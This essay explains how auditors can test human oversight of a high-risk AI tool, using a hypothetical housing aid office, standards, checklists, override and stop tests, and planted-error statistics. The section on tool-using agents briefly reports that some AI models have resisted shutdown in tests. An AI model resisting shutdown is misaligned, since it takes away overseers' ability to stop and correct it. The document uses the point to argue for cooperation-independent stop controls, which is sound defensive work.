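- **Impact assessment (A.5.2 to A.5.5).** The organisation has a process for assessing impacts, documents the results, and covers individuals, groups and society.
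- **Information for users (A.8.2).** The software company gives the office documentation on the tool, which should include its known weaknesses and how to override it.
- **Responsible use (A.9.2 to A.9.4).** The organisation has processes and objectives for using AI responsibly and keeps to the intended use. For the office, this is the natural place for rules on review times and overrides.

An organisation need not adopt every control in the standard. It draws up a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It may add its own controls, and the statement must reflect every risk the organisation has identified and the measures against each one. The software company might exclude the controls on responsible use because it sells the tool and does not decide housing cases itself. That could be a good justification, but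 the company's certificate would then not cover how officers work.

NIST has published a table that matches the subcategories of the AI RMF to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table matches Map 3.5, on oversight processes, to controls on responsible design, technical documentation and information for users. For Manage 2.4, on deactivating a system, it lists the same controls and one on intended use. Neither entry includes the control on verification and validation, although the table lists that control for many other outcomes, such as the evaluation of safety risks. An organisation can still test its stop function under that control, but a company that uses the table to decide what evidence to collect on oversight will collect mainly descriptions.

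### What the impact assessment assumes about officers

ISO/IEC 42001 defines an AI system impact assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the system's impacts on individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on when and how to carry out such an assessment and how to document it. It contains no certification requirements, so an auditor would use it to judge whether an assessment is thorough.

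The line on mitigation is often the most revealing part of the assessment for human oversight. The housing office's assessment will probably list wrong refusals as a harm and officer review as the measure against it. The remaining risk then depends on how many errors officers catch. If officers correct 90 per cent of the tool's 500 wrong recommendations a month, 50 remain, and if they correct 40 per cent, 300 remain. Over a year, the difference between the two assumptions is 3,000 wrong decisions, not counting any errors the officers add.

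An auditor should therefore ask where the figure came from. If it came from a planted-error test, she can examine the test. If the assessment gives no figure and only rates the remaining risk as "low", the office has assumed that oversight works, so the document can't be used as evidence that it does.

### A certification audit in two stages

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, which divides a first certification audit into two stages.

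Suppose the software company applies for a certificate. In stage 1, the auditors study its documents to decide whether it is ready for stage 2. They read the scope, the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability, and check that the company has planned and carried out internal audits and management reviews. They might notice that the statement lists officer review as a measure against wrong refusals, but that nobody at the company is responsible for telling customers how to organise it. The company would normally fix this before stage 2.

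In stage 2, the auditors examine whether the company does what its documents describe and whether the management system is effective. They interview staff, watch them work and follow samples through the records. If the company sells twelve products and the auditors pick three at random, the housing tool has a one in four chance of being included. In practice, they would probably give more weight to risky products, which would make the housing tool more likely to be picked.

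Suppose the auditors do pick the housing tool. The company's procedure requires a test of the override before each release. The auditors find a report for version 4.1, but customers are using version 4.3, and nobody repeated the test. The missing test is a nonconformity even if the override in version 4.3 works, because the company did not follow its own procedure.

An audit can also miss a real fault. Suppose the company tested version 4.3 on time, but its test script checks only that the screen shows "granted" after an officer changes a refusal, and does not check the letter that follows. The auditors see a complete report, signed by the right person, and may well find nothing wrong, even though three of every forty overridden cases still produce a refusal letter. A good auditor might question the script or ask for a demonstration, but a single demonstration would probably miss a fault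 this infrequent.

Once the company has dealt with any nonconformities, it can receive a certificate, normally for three years with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company has a process for testing releases, and that independent auditors found the process working in the cases they sampled. It isn't evidence that the override in the housing tool works today. To check the override, the housing office's auditor needs to get the test report for the installed version, including the script, or run a test herself.

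She should also read the certificate's scope. ISO/IEC note that when an organisation is part of a larger entity, the term "organisation" refers only to the part within the scope of the management system. A certificate for the company's hospital software division would carry the same company logo but would not cover housing aid. If the city office itself held a certificate, she would still have to check that the scope included the housing tool.

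### Seven checks on oversight, all of them controls

Certification covers a management system, whereas the AI Act sets requirements for individual AI systems, so work based on the Act might be more likely to include tests of oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements down into concrete verification activities, drawing on standards, an auditors' manual and research. It classifies each activity as a control or a test. Controls are process-based safeguards such as governance structures and documentation, and tests are empirical evaluations of how a system behaves under specified conditions.

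The seven activities listed under human agency and oversight are all classified as controls. In three of them, an assessor confirms that a human operator can take over at any time, assesses whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, and checks that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight mechanisms. Three more concern users' informed consent, adjustable preferences and the option to switch AI functions on or off. The last concerns a tamper-evident log of the system's actions.

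Their list for technical robustness also has seven activities, but five are tests, including stress testing and deliberate fault injection. The other two are controls, namely backup components and a mechanism for handing over to a human when the system fails. In both lists, the activities that involve a human taking over count as controls.

The classification is partly a matter of labels. An assessor can hardly confirm that an operator is able to take over "at any time" without trying it at several times, which is a test by Buscemi and colleagues' definition. But a company that reads the word "control" may reasonably conclude that a documented override function is enough, and its engineers would then inject faults into the servers but never into the officers' queue.

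The list also fits Article 14 only loosely. None of the seven activities addresses automation bias, and the three on users' choices do little for the housing office, where the people at risk are applicants rather than users. Buscemi and colleagues describe their mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and they treat controls and tests as complementary. However, they say that the empirical evidence of compliance comes from testing, and they propose no tests for oversight.

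### A checklist with 488 questions

One way to improve a vague checklist is to make it more detailed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for recruitment systems in which a large language model from another company reads CVs and scores applicants. Researchers in Pisa wrote it with compliance staff and developers at a bank. It has 94 items and 488 guiding questions, covering Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and Annex IV, on technical documentation.

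Many of these questions are hard to answer with a tick. The record-keeping questions include how the system logs a deployer's decision to suspend it, and what the log must contain to show that the suspension came "without undue delay", such as the time between the first risk flag and the suspension. A company that hasn't considered this will notice the gap when it tries to answer. The questions about design choices include which features of a candidate the developers assume will predict job performance.

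One question on Article 14 is which information and interpretability tools help overseers interpret the output properly. Punzi and colleagues explain that recruiters should understand why a candidate received a score, so that they can detect errors and override the recommendation if necessary. The evidence they suggest includes the output of interpretability techniques, such as an analysis of which features contributed to the score. This would show that an explanation exists, but not whether a recruiter who reads it can tell a bad score from a good one, which is the ability the law is about.

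Another limit is outside the provider's control. A company that builds on a closed model receives only high-level documentation from the model's developer, while the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive the fuller technical documentation. Punzi and colleagues argue that the provider may be unable to produce some of the evidence, although it remains legally responsible for the finished system. The recruiters who use the tool also lack this information. If the housing tool relied on such a model, the software company might not know why its scores for students dropped after an update.

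### Checklists against empirical tests

Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with experiments. Besides the stop button, their sample checklist items cover whether overseers have been made aware of their own tendency to overtrust AI outputs and have received adequate training.

The first argument for such checklist items is that an auditor can go through them in an afternoon. An empirical test, according to Langer and colleagues, needs people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction to plan it and to analyse and interpret the results. Reliable conclusions often require several studies, and an organisation may have to repeat them after the system or the staff changes.

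But the advantage shrinks as checklists become more detailed. If each of the 488 recruitment questions takes half an hour to answer with evidence, the whole list would take one person 244 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. An average article has nearly 70 questions and would take about 35 hours. A test in which 20 housing officers each spend four hours on prepared files takes 80 hours of their time, plus time for design and analysis. Checking one article still takes less time than the test, but the difference is no longer tenfold.

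Another argument for documentary evidence is that it is easier to compare. Buscemi and colleagues want a shared structure for verification so that regulators, auditors and companies can compare evidence across systems and sectors. If every housing office answers the same questions, a supervisory authority can see at once which offices have no stop procedure. Experimental results are harder to compare, since officers at one office may have caught fewer errors only because their test files were more difficult.

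But offices that give identical answers can differ greatly. "Officers have received training" is true of an office that shows a ten-minute video and of one that runs a two-day course with practice cases. The answer does not show whether officers catch wrong refusals, which is what the authority cares about. Comparison works best for yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone is authorized to stop the tool on a Sunday.

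Small firms have perhaps the strongest interest in a clear list. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete, testable standards, providers and deployers will remain unsure whether they comply, and that this uncertainty affects small businesses without a compliance department most. Some may decide not to use AI at all. A list of fixed items tells a small firm what to do, but it can reassure the firm about the law only if the items have some legal standing, for example because they come from a harmonised standard. The European draft on human oversight is not yet a harmonised standard.

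An organisation can tick every box on a checklist without overseeing its system effectively. Langer and colleagues point out that checklists can also grow without end, since one could specify the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of a shift, and then specify each item in finer detail. They also warn that if standards are vague, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation under audit could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. For example, a housing office that gave officers forty seconds a case might argue afterwards that short reviews keep them alert.

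An auditor is much more likely to find this kind of problem by comparing documents with each other. A six-minute review procedure and a target of 15 cases an hour can each look reasonable alone, but together they require an officer to do 90 minutes of work for every hour on duty. Missing documents are also evidence. If no one can produce a procedure for stopping the tool, the auditor can conclude without an experiment that the supervisor is poorly prepared to stop it.

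Checklists would also be more useful if they required results. Instead of ticking "there is a stop button", an office could give the date, software version and outcome of the last stop during a payment run. For training, it could report how many officers correctly identified the tool's known weaknesses, and for overtrust, what share of wrong recommendations officers accepted in the last test. A small office might have to leave the overtrust answer blank, but the auditor would at least see from the blank where to test, whereas a tick beside "made aware" would suggest that nothing was left to examine.

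## Evidence from functional tests: stopping, overriding and reversing the system

A functional test checks whether a control works as described. The tester performs an action, such as overriding a refusal, and traces its effects through every system that depends on the result. This gives the most direct evidence of an overseer's causal power and doesn't require a sample of officers.

### Preparing a test copy

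Tests on real applicants could harm them, so the tester works in a copy of the live system with invented applicants. The copy needs the same software version, settings and user roles as the live tool. It also needs working copies of the systems that receive the tool's decisions, which in the housing office are the letter service, the payment system and the online portal for applicants. Developers often replace such systems with a stub, a small program that returns "received" for every message. If a stub replaces the letter service, the tester cannot detect an override that changes the decision on the screen but not in the letter.

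The tester should write down the expected result before each test, because she may be tempted afterwards to decide that an odd result was intended. She should also record every difference between the test copy and the live system.

### Disregarding, overriding and reversing a decision

To test whether officers can disregard a recommendation, the tester prepares two identical files and sets the recommendation by hand, to "grant" in one and "refuse" in the other. She logs in as an officer, chooses to decide without the tool, and grants the aid in both cases. Everything that follows should be the same for both files, including the letters, the payments and the place in any later queue. If the fraud team receives the file marked "refuse" before the other, the recommendation still has an effect that the officer couldn't switch off. The log should show for each file who made the decision, when,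 and that it was made without the recommendation.

The override test starts with a recommended refusal that no officer has approved. The tester changes it to a grant of 400 euros a month and waits for the evening print run. The override should produce one letter granting 400 euros, one payment order for that amount and the word "granted" on the portal. She should check the results again the next morning, because some systems recalculate all open cases overnight and may overwrite the officer's decision. The log should contain the original recommendation, the new decision, the officer's name, and confirmations from the letter and payment systems. The tester then repeats the test from grant to refusal, because the two changes may use different code.

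Testing a reversal requires a decision that has already taken effect. Suppose the office refused an applicant on 1 March, closed the file and informed the city's energy office, which then stopped a heating supplement. On 20 April, the tester withdraws the refusal and grants 400 euros a month from 1 March. The expected result is a letter withdrawing the old decision, a reopened file, 800 euros for March and April, and a correction sent to the energy office. The correction is the easiest to miss, because the housing tool may have no record of who received the original decision. The log should keep the old decision and link the new one to it.

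No software can reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime. The tester should list such consequences, because the office can prevent them only if officers catch the error before the letter goes out.

### Stopping the system

For the stop test, the tester starts a payment run for 1,000 invented tenants and presses the stop button after the tool has sent 400 orders. The tool should send no new orders after the time limit, and the screen should show that it has stopped and which payments are still open. The officers then complete the run by hand, and the tester compares the test bank's records with the list of tenants. Each tenant should have received the right amount exactly once. The log should show who stopped the tool, when it received the command, and when it sent the last order.

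The riskiest time to stop the tool is between sending a payment order and recording it. If the tool sends order 401 and stops before recording it, the officers or the restarted tool will probably send it again. The tester may need an engineer to pause the program at exactly this point. A common remedy is to give every payment a unique number so the bank can reject duplicates.

She should also repeat the tests under less convenient conditions:

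| Condition | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Tries each function as a trainee, an officer, the supervisor and the supervisor's deputy, including on a Sunday | Everyone can use the powers assigned to them without a colleague's password. The tool blocks everyone else and logs the attempt. |
| Heavy load | Submits a month's 10,000 applications within an hour, then overrides a case and presses stop | Both commands take effect within the time limit, ahead of the waiting applications |
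| Loss of connection | Cuts the network after an officer clicks "grant" but before the screen confirms it | The screen shows the change as unconfirmed, and no refusal letter goes out in the meantime |
| Restart | Restarts the servers after a stop | The tool stays stopped until an authorised person starts it, and all earlier overrides remain in place |

Heavy load matters because people tend to press stop when something has gone wrong, and a faulty tool may be producing far more work than usual. If the stop command is queued behind 10,000 applications, it may not take effect until the tool has processed them all.

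To rule out an override failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher at 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs 299 successful overrides with no failures. A script can run that many tests overnight. But software faults seldom occur at random, so 20 overrides in the last minute before the print run may reveal more faults than 300 at ten in the morning.

### Timing the whole chain

An intervention that works may still come too late. Suppose the tool raises an alert at 17:30 because refusals have doubled, and the letters leave at 18:00. The supervisor has to open the alert and decide what to do, and the system has to carry out the stop, all within 30 minutes. Timed drills in the office give these figures:

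| Step | Median (minutes) | 95th percentile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert waits in the queue | 20 | 55 |
| Supervisor decides | 6 | 6 |
| System carries out the stop | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 63 |

At the median waiting time, the stop comes two minutes before the letters go out. At the 95th percentile, the waiting time that only one alert in 20 exceeds, it comes 33 minutes after they have gone. A test report that gave only the median waiting time would be misleading, because the design fails when alerts wait much longer than that.

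Deciding and stopping take eight minutes together, so the supervisor has to open the alert within 22 minutes. The two percentiles show only that between 5 and 50 per cent of alerts wait longer than this, so the tester needs the individual waiting times to narrow the range. If deciding times vary as well, she should measure the total time for each alert, because the 95th percentiles of separate steps don't generally add up to the 95th percentile of the total. She should stop timing when the letter service holds the letters, not when the supervisor clicks.

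Faster decisions would hardly help. If the supervisor took three minutes instead of six, the slowest cases would still take an hour in total. The office could put a second person on duty, or the tool could hold the letters automatically when nobody has opened the alert after 20 minutes. With an automatic hold, an unanswered alert would delay letters, which is usually much less harmful than sending wrong refusals.

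### Automated lane keeping as a model

Vehicle regulators have made an automatic fallback of this kind compulsory. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed, at up to 130 km/h, without further driver input. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the UN treaty register lists 57 parties to it.

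When the system reaches its limits, for example at roadworks or after a sensor fault, it must issue a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. The demand combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration and must escalate within four seconds. The system keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill. The manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure, when it may start immediately.

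During the manoeuvre, the system switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At a constant 130 km/h, the car would travel about 360 metres in the ten seconds, and then need at least nine more seconds and 160 metres to stop. The system must stop the car where the risk is lowest under the circumstances, which can mean changing lanes if it is able to. Afterwards, the car may not move off without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

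The United Nations also requires the system to check in advance that the driver is able to respond. It must find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver and issue a transition demand no later than 15 seconds after the warning starts. The tool could similarly ask the housing supervisor to confirm that she is on duty before it starts a payment run, since tracking her eyes would be intrusive and of little use.

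Drivers can override the system by steering with enough force for long enough, or by braking harder than the system does. They can also switch it off with a dedicated control, which must be protected against accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press. After deactivation, no other function that keeps the car moving may take over automatically. A stop button in the housing office would have the equivalent fault if it switched off the current tool and returned its cases to last year's version without telling staff.

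The regulation's introduction states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but a later paragraph allows the system to weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. That exception is sensible, but it changes the expected result of a test. A tester should look for similar exceptions in the housing tool, such as a rule that blocks grants above the legal maximum.

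### How the lane keeping tests work, and what will replace them

The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, carries out or witnesses the tests. The track tests must include driver overrides. On public roads, the testers must override the system with the steering wheel, the accelerator and the brake. They also check that each condition for a transition demand triggers one, and that a minimum risk manoeuvre ends only when the driver takes over or the vehicle reaches a standstill.

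The authority chooses the test parameters, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to a known test. The pass criteria come from the technical requirements, which are written to cover any combination of conditions the system is designed for. Article 14 of the AI Act sets no criteria this specific, so an auditor of the housing tool first has to agree on figures such as the time limit for a stop.

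The authority must also simulate an internal fault in at least one unit of the system. It doesn't test several failures at once, which is understandable given the number of combinations. But real incidents may well involve more than one failure. In the housing office, the tester could at least combine conditions that tend to occur together, such as heavy load and a slow connection on the last day of the month.

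Newer rules rely less on such tests. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a co-chair of the group working on them had explained in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, monitoring in service and the safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe), and less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Auditors therefore have more documents to review, with the weaknesses documents have, but monitoring in service can reveal problems that no test track would.

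The new UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, isn't in force yet. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. Regulation No. 157 will probably continue alongside it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a change that would stop No. 157 applying to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules. Anyone using No. 157 as a criterion should also check its supplements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) summarises a 2025 supplement on lane changes and the terminology for engine starts.

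### Emergency stops on machinery

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the function be available at all times, and that it take priority over all other functions. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. It may only allow a restart, which needs a separate command.

The machine can lose power at once or after a controlled halt, whichever is safer. For a payment run, the controlled halt is almost certainly better, because the tool can finish recording the order it has just sent. ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a backup to other protective measures, not a replacement for them, so a provider could not justify a tool that makes frequent errors on the grounds that it has a stop button.

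The single action differs from the double press that the United Nations suggests for cars. A halted press or conveyor belt is nearly always safer than a running one, so an accidental stop does little harm, whereas a car at 130 km/h with nobody in control is extremely dangerous. The housing tool needs both approaches. Holding letters for an hour harms hardly anyone, so one click should be enough. Abandoning a payment run can leave tenants without rent money, so a confirmation step is reasonable, as long as it doesn't require a second person who may be unavailable.

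### AI agents that use tools

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps using other software, such as e-mail, databases or payment systems. Suppose the next version of the housing tool is an agent that writes to employers for missing payslips, books home visits and prepares payments. Stopping the AI model would no longer be enough, because e-mails may already be queued, programs the agent started may keep running, and its credentials (the passwords and access keys it uses) may remain valid.

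The tester could have the agent schedule 50 e-mails to employers over two hours and start a helper program that compares bank statements. She presses stop after ten e-mails have been sent. The other 40 should not be sent, the helper program should end, and any attempt to use the agent's access key should fail. She has to watch the mail server, the case database and the payment system until at least the end of the two hours, when the last e-mail was due. The agent's own log is a poor source because it may stop recording when the agent stops.

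The office also needs a list of the work the agent left unfinished. Ten employers have received a request for payslips, and someone has to read their replies. If the stop cancels the agent's credentials immediately, the agent can't cancel the home visits it has booked. It is safer to have officers, or a separate program with very limited rights, do this cleanup than to keep the agent's access open.

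Stop functions for agents are often poorly documented. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents by academic researchers, found that some act autonomously and have no documented way to stop them. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends limiting what agents can access and planning how to take them offline when they malfunction. In tests, some AI models have resisted being shut down, so a stop function should work without the agent's cooperation.

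### Logs as proof that an intervention took effect

A tester can watch the letter arrive, but an auditor who comes months later mostly has to rely on logs. Two draft standards cover what those logs should contain. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), deals with event logging in AI systems generally. CEN/CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, from May 2026, refers to it and adds requirements for the AI Act. Both can still change before publication.

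According to ISO/IEC, a log entry can include the time, source, event type, data and an indicator of importance. ISO/IEC gives "user override event" as an example of an event type. For the override in the housing office, the entry might list 14:02:10 as the time, officer 17 as the source, and the change from refusal to a grant of 400 euros in a particular case as the data.

Such an entry proves that the tool received the override, but not that the letter changed. To check the letter, the auditor needs entries with the same case number from the letter service and the payment system. The ISO/IEC draft requires logging functions to make connections between events traceable, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A provider might argue that the letter service is not part of the AI system. The office can avoid this dispute by including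 the letter service's log in its own contract or procedures.

Clock errors can also mislead an auditor. Suppose an officer overrides a refusal at 17:59:50, and the letter service prints the letter at 18:00:00. If the letter service's clock is 15 seconds slow, its log records the printing at 17:59:45, and the override appears to have come too late. ISO/IEC only recommend timestamps, with an accuracy that suits the event, but the technical documentation has to justify the accuracy of any timestamps the system uses. For lane keeping systems, the United Nations limits timestamp error to one second either way.

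CEN/CENELEC's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which makes it useful for oversight. If an officer overrides a refusal and no grant letter follows, the missing letter counts as an event. To log it, the system needs a rule such as "after an override, expect confirmation from the letter service before the next print run". The tester can then block a confirmation in the test copy and check that the log entry appears.

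The definition of traceability in the same draft is less helpful. It concerns whether an authority or the provider can verify from the logs that the system operated as the approved version and within its intended purpose. A tool could meet this definition even if overrides disappeared in the letter service. The ISO/IEC draft has a separate heading for log entries triggered by human oversight. The headings in CEN/CENELEC's draft mention human review only for remote biometric identification, although interventions may also count as events that help deployers monitor a system.

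If a harm is irreversible, CEN/CENELEC would require the provider to ensure that logs remain available until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, a tenant who loses her flat in spring may not appeal until autumn, too late to use logs that the office deletes after three months.

The lane keeping rules tie automation to logging most strictly, because the driver cannot activate the system unless its data recorder works. The recorder must store how the driver switched the system off (with the button, steering wheel, accelerator or brake) and when the system suppressed the driver's input. The software version must be identifiable for every event. A tester can check whether the housing tool has the same safeguard by switching off logging in the copy, or filling the log storage, and then starting a payment run. If the run starts anyway, the office could later be unable to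 prove which interventions worked.

### After a passed test

Even if the housing tool passes every test, a later update to the letter service could break the override without any change to the tool itself. The office should therefore repeat at least the most important tests after each update to any connected system. An officer could also override the refusal of an invented applicant in the live system every week, to reveal faults that don't exist in the test copy.

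The test also covers only the case where a person wants to intervene and knows where. The tester overrode a refusal because she was following a test plan, but an officer has to find the wrong refusals herself. A car can pass all its override tests even if many drivers would fail to look up from their phones when it signals them to take over. Measuring how many wrong recommendations officers notice requires testing the officers.

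## Evidence from tests with overseers: planted errors

In a planted-error test, the tester mixes deliberately wrong outputs with right ones and records which ones the overseers reject. This takes more preparation than a functional test, because somebody has to establish the right answer for every file beforehand. The result depends on which errors the tester plants, how many there are, and what the overseers know about the test.

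### The "forced error" mode in the Spanish guide

Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, AESIA (2025), proposes such a test in its non-binding guide to Article 14 of the AI Act. The guide suggests that a high-risk system may include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately generates some wrong outputs to test the judgement and possible overconfidence of the people who will use it. AESIA proposes this mode, together with training, to keep overseers aware of automation bias.

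The provider builds the mode and describes it in the manuals. The deployer runs it before the system goes live and later as a training exercise, and analyses how people respond. This division of labour is sensible because the software company knows how to make its tool produce a convincing error, and only the housing office can test its own officers.

One of AESIA's examples closely resembles the housing office case. A system for granting social aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount. A tester should score these steps separately, because an official who rejects a wrong amount and enters another wrong amount has detected the error, but the family still gets the wrong amount.

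AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because it could lead to real errors in live use. If an officer accepted a planted refusal in a real application, the office might send the refusal letter. A drawback of the restriction is that officers in a test environment know they are being tested and that no tenant will suffer if they are careless.

The guide doesn't specify how many errors to plant, how difficult they should be or what share officers must catch, so an office could follow it by planting ten glaring errors that everyone spots. Gaube and colleagues point out that detection depends partly on how easy the errors are to spot, so the tester should include errors of the kind the tool makes. Refusals overturned on appeal are a good source, because an officer has already missed the error in each one. But people appeal against only some errors, and hardly anyone appeals against a wrong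 grant, so the tester should also recheck a random sample of old files.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers with cases that are known to be wrong, which gives officers practice in rejecting outputs. If the office uses the same mode for training and testing, it needs new cases for the test, because officers will remember the ones from training.

### Airport screening and medical devices

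Airports plant errors during live work. In threat image projection, software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, she sees a message that the threat was artificial and checks the bag again for real ones. She also sees a message if she misses it. Screeners know that artificial threats occur but not when, so the airport can measure their attention on an ordinary shift.

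This is safe because the threat exists only on the screen and the software reveals it within seconds. A planted refusal in the housing tool could reach the letter service before anyone revealed it. The office could follow the airport's method more closely by placing invented applicants in the live queue, so that accepting an error would harm no real tenant. The office would have to keep these applicants out of the payments and statistics, and disguise them well, because officers would soon recognise an address that doesn't exist.

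Medical device manufacturers test their products with users before selling them. The international standard IEC 62366-1 requires them to identify situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm, and to evaluate the finished interface in those situations. The standard sets no number of participants, but 2016 guidance on human factors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least 15 from each distinct group of users. The housing officers and their supervisor would probably count as separate groups. The FDA also advises manufacturers not to use their own employees as participants, except in rare cases. This would be a good rule for AI providers too, because the software company's staff know the tool's weaknesses much better than a housing officer does.

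Fifteen participants are enough to discover common problems. If one user in five makes a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of the 15 makes it is about 96 per cent. But 15 participants are too few to measure a failure rate. Even if all of them perform a task correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The FDA deals with this by asking manufacturers to investigate the cause of each serious mistake instead of setting a success rate. The housing office should investigate the causes of missed errors in the same way, but it also needs the rates, because it has to know whether its officers prevent more wrong decisions than they cause.

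### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose ten officers each review 20 files, which gives 200 judgements. The tool's recommendation is wrong in 40 of them.

| | Recommendation wrong (40) | Recommendation right (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer rejects it | 28 | 16 |
| Officer accepts it | 12 | 144 |

Officers reject 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations, a hit rate of 0.70. They also reject 16 of the 160 right recommendations, a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

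Neither rate means much alone, because an officer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. Overall accuracy can also mislead. These officers judged 172 of 200 cases correctly, or 86 per cent. A more trusting team that rejected only 20 wrong recommendations and 8 right ones would have the same accuracy but miss half the errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) also criticises evaluations of AI assistance because measures of accuracy and reliance do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require before they decide.

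Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for this kind of problem. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from her response bias (how readily she rejects an output). If officers reject more wrong recommendations after a training course, they may have learned to see the errors or just become more suspicious of everything. The office would want to keep the course in the first case but probably not in the second.

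The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). It is based on the idea that each recommendation looks suspicious to some degree. The levels of suspicion for right recommendations form a bell curve around a low average, and those for wrong recommendations form a bell curve around a higher one. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the basic model, in which the curves have the same width and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the overseer can only guess.

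The officer rejects every recommendation above some threshold of suspicion. In the example, 10 per cent of the right recommendations exceed the threshold, so it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for right recommendations. 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations exceed it, so the centre of the curve for wrong recommendations lies 0.52 standard deviations above the threshold. Adding the two distances gives a d′ of 1.80, or about 1.81 without rounding. The more trusting team has a d′ of about 1.64, so the teams differ mostly in their thresholds.

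Auditors who compare reports should check how each one expresses the threshold. A negative value means a tendency to reject outputs in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which deals with AI models as overseers, but a tendency to accept them in *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

### How much a sample of officers can show

With 28 hits in 40 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 0.55 to 0.82, so the officers might miss anywhere from about 18 to 45 per cent of errors. The interval for d′ is roughly 1.3 to 2.3.

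These intervals assume that the judgements are independent, but they are probably not. Each officer judged four wrong recommendations, and an officer who misses one is more likely to miss another. Statisticians call this clustering and estimate its effect with the formula 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgements per officer and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.3, the formula gives 1.9, so the 40 judgements carry as much information as 40 / 1.9, or about 21, independent ones. The interval for the hit rate widens to about 0.49 to 0.85.

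Clustering also affects what the average means. A total of 28 out of 40 could mean that seven officers caught all four errors and three caught none. An applicant's chances would then depend on who opened the file, and the office should find out what those three officers lack before it redesigns the screen for everyone. If each officer had caught two or three errors, a common cause such as missing information would be more likely. A test report should therefore give each officer's results, without names if necessary.

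Files can cause clustering too. If all ten officers review the same 20 files, the test contains only four different errors, and one unusually difficult payslip could lower the hit rate by 25 percentage points. A better test uses many different errors and gives some files to several officers, so that the tester can distinguish hard files from weak reviewers.

### When errors are rarer or officers know about the test

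One recommendation in five is wrong in the example test, but in live use it is one in 20. The difference matters even if the officers behave in exactly the same way:

| Officers' behaviour | Wrong decisions in the test (200 files, 40 errors) | Wrong decisions in a live month (10,000 files, 500 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 40 | 500 |
| Hit rate 0.70, false-alarm rate 0.10 | 28 | 1,100 |
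| Hit rate 0.40, false-alarm rate 0.02 | 27 | 490 |

In the test, the officers with a hit rate of 0.70 reduce wrong decisions by almost a third. In live use, the same rates would more than double wrong decisions, because there are many more correct recommendations to overturn. The last row shows officers with the same d′ who demand more evidence before rejecting a recommendation. They catch far fewer errors, but they do slightly better than a policy of accepting everything.

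Officers will probably move towards the last row on their own as errors become rarer. In a 2005 laboratory study modelled on baggage screening, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Such a shift may be a reasonable adjustment rather than laziness. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how the best threshold depends on sensitivity, how common the signal is, and how good or bad each outcome is.

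If all wrong decisions count equally, officers with a d′ of 1.8 would make the fewest in live use by catching only about 23 per cent of the tool's errors and rejecting fewer than 1 per cent of its right recommendations. The office would still make about 437 wrong decisions a month. If better information on the screen raised d′ to 3, the best threshold would reduce that to about 213. Helping officers tell right recommendations from wrong ones could therefore greatly reduce wrong decisions, while telling them to be more vigilant could easily increase them.

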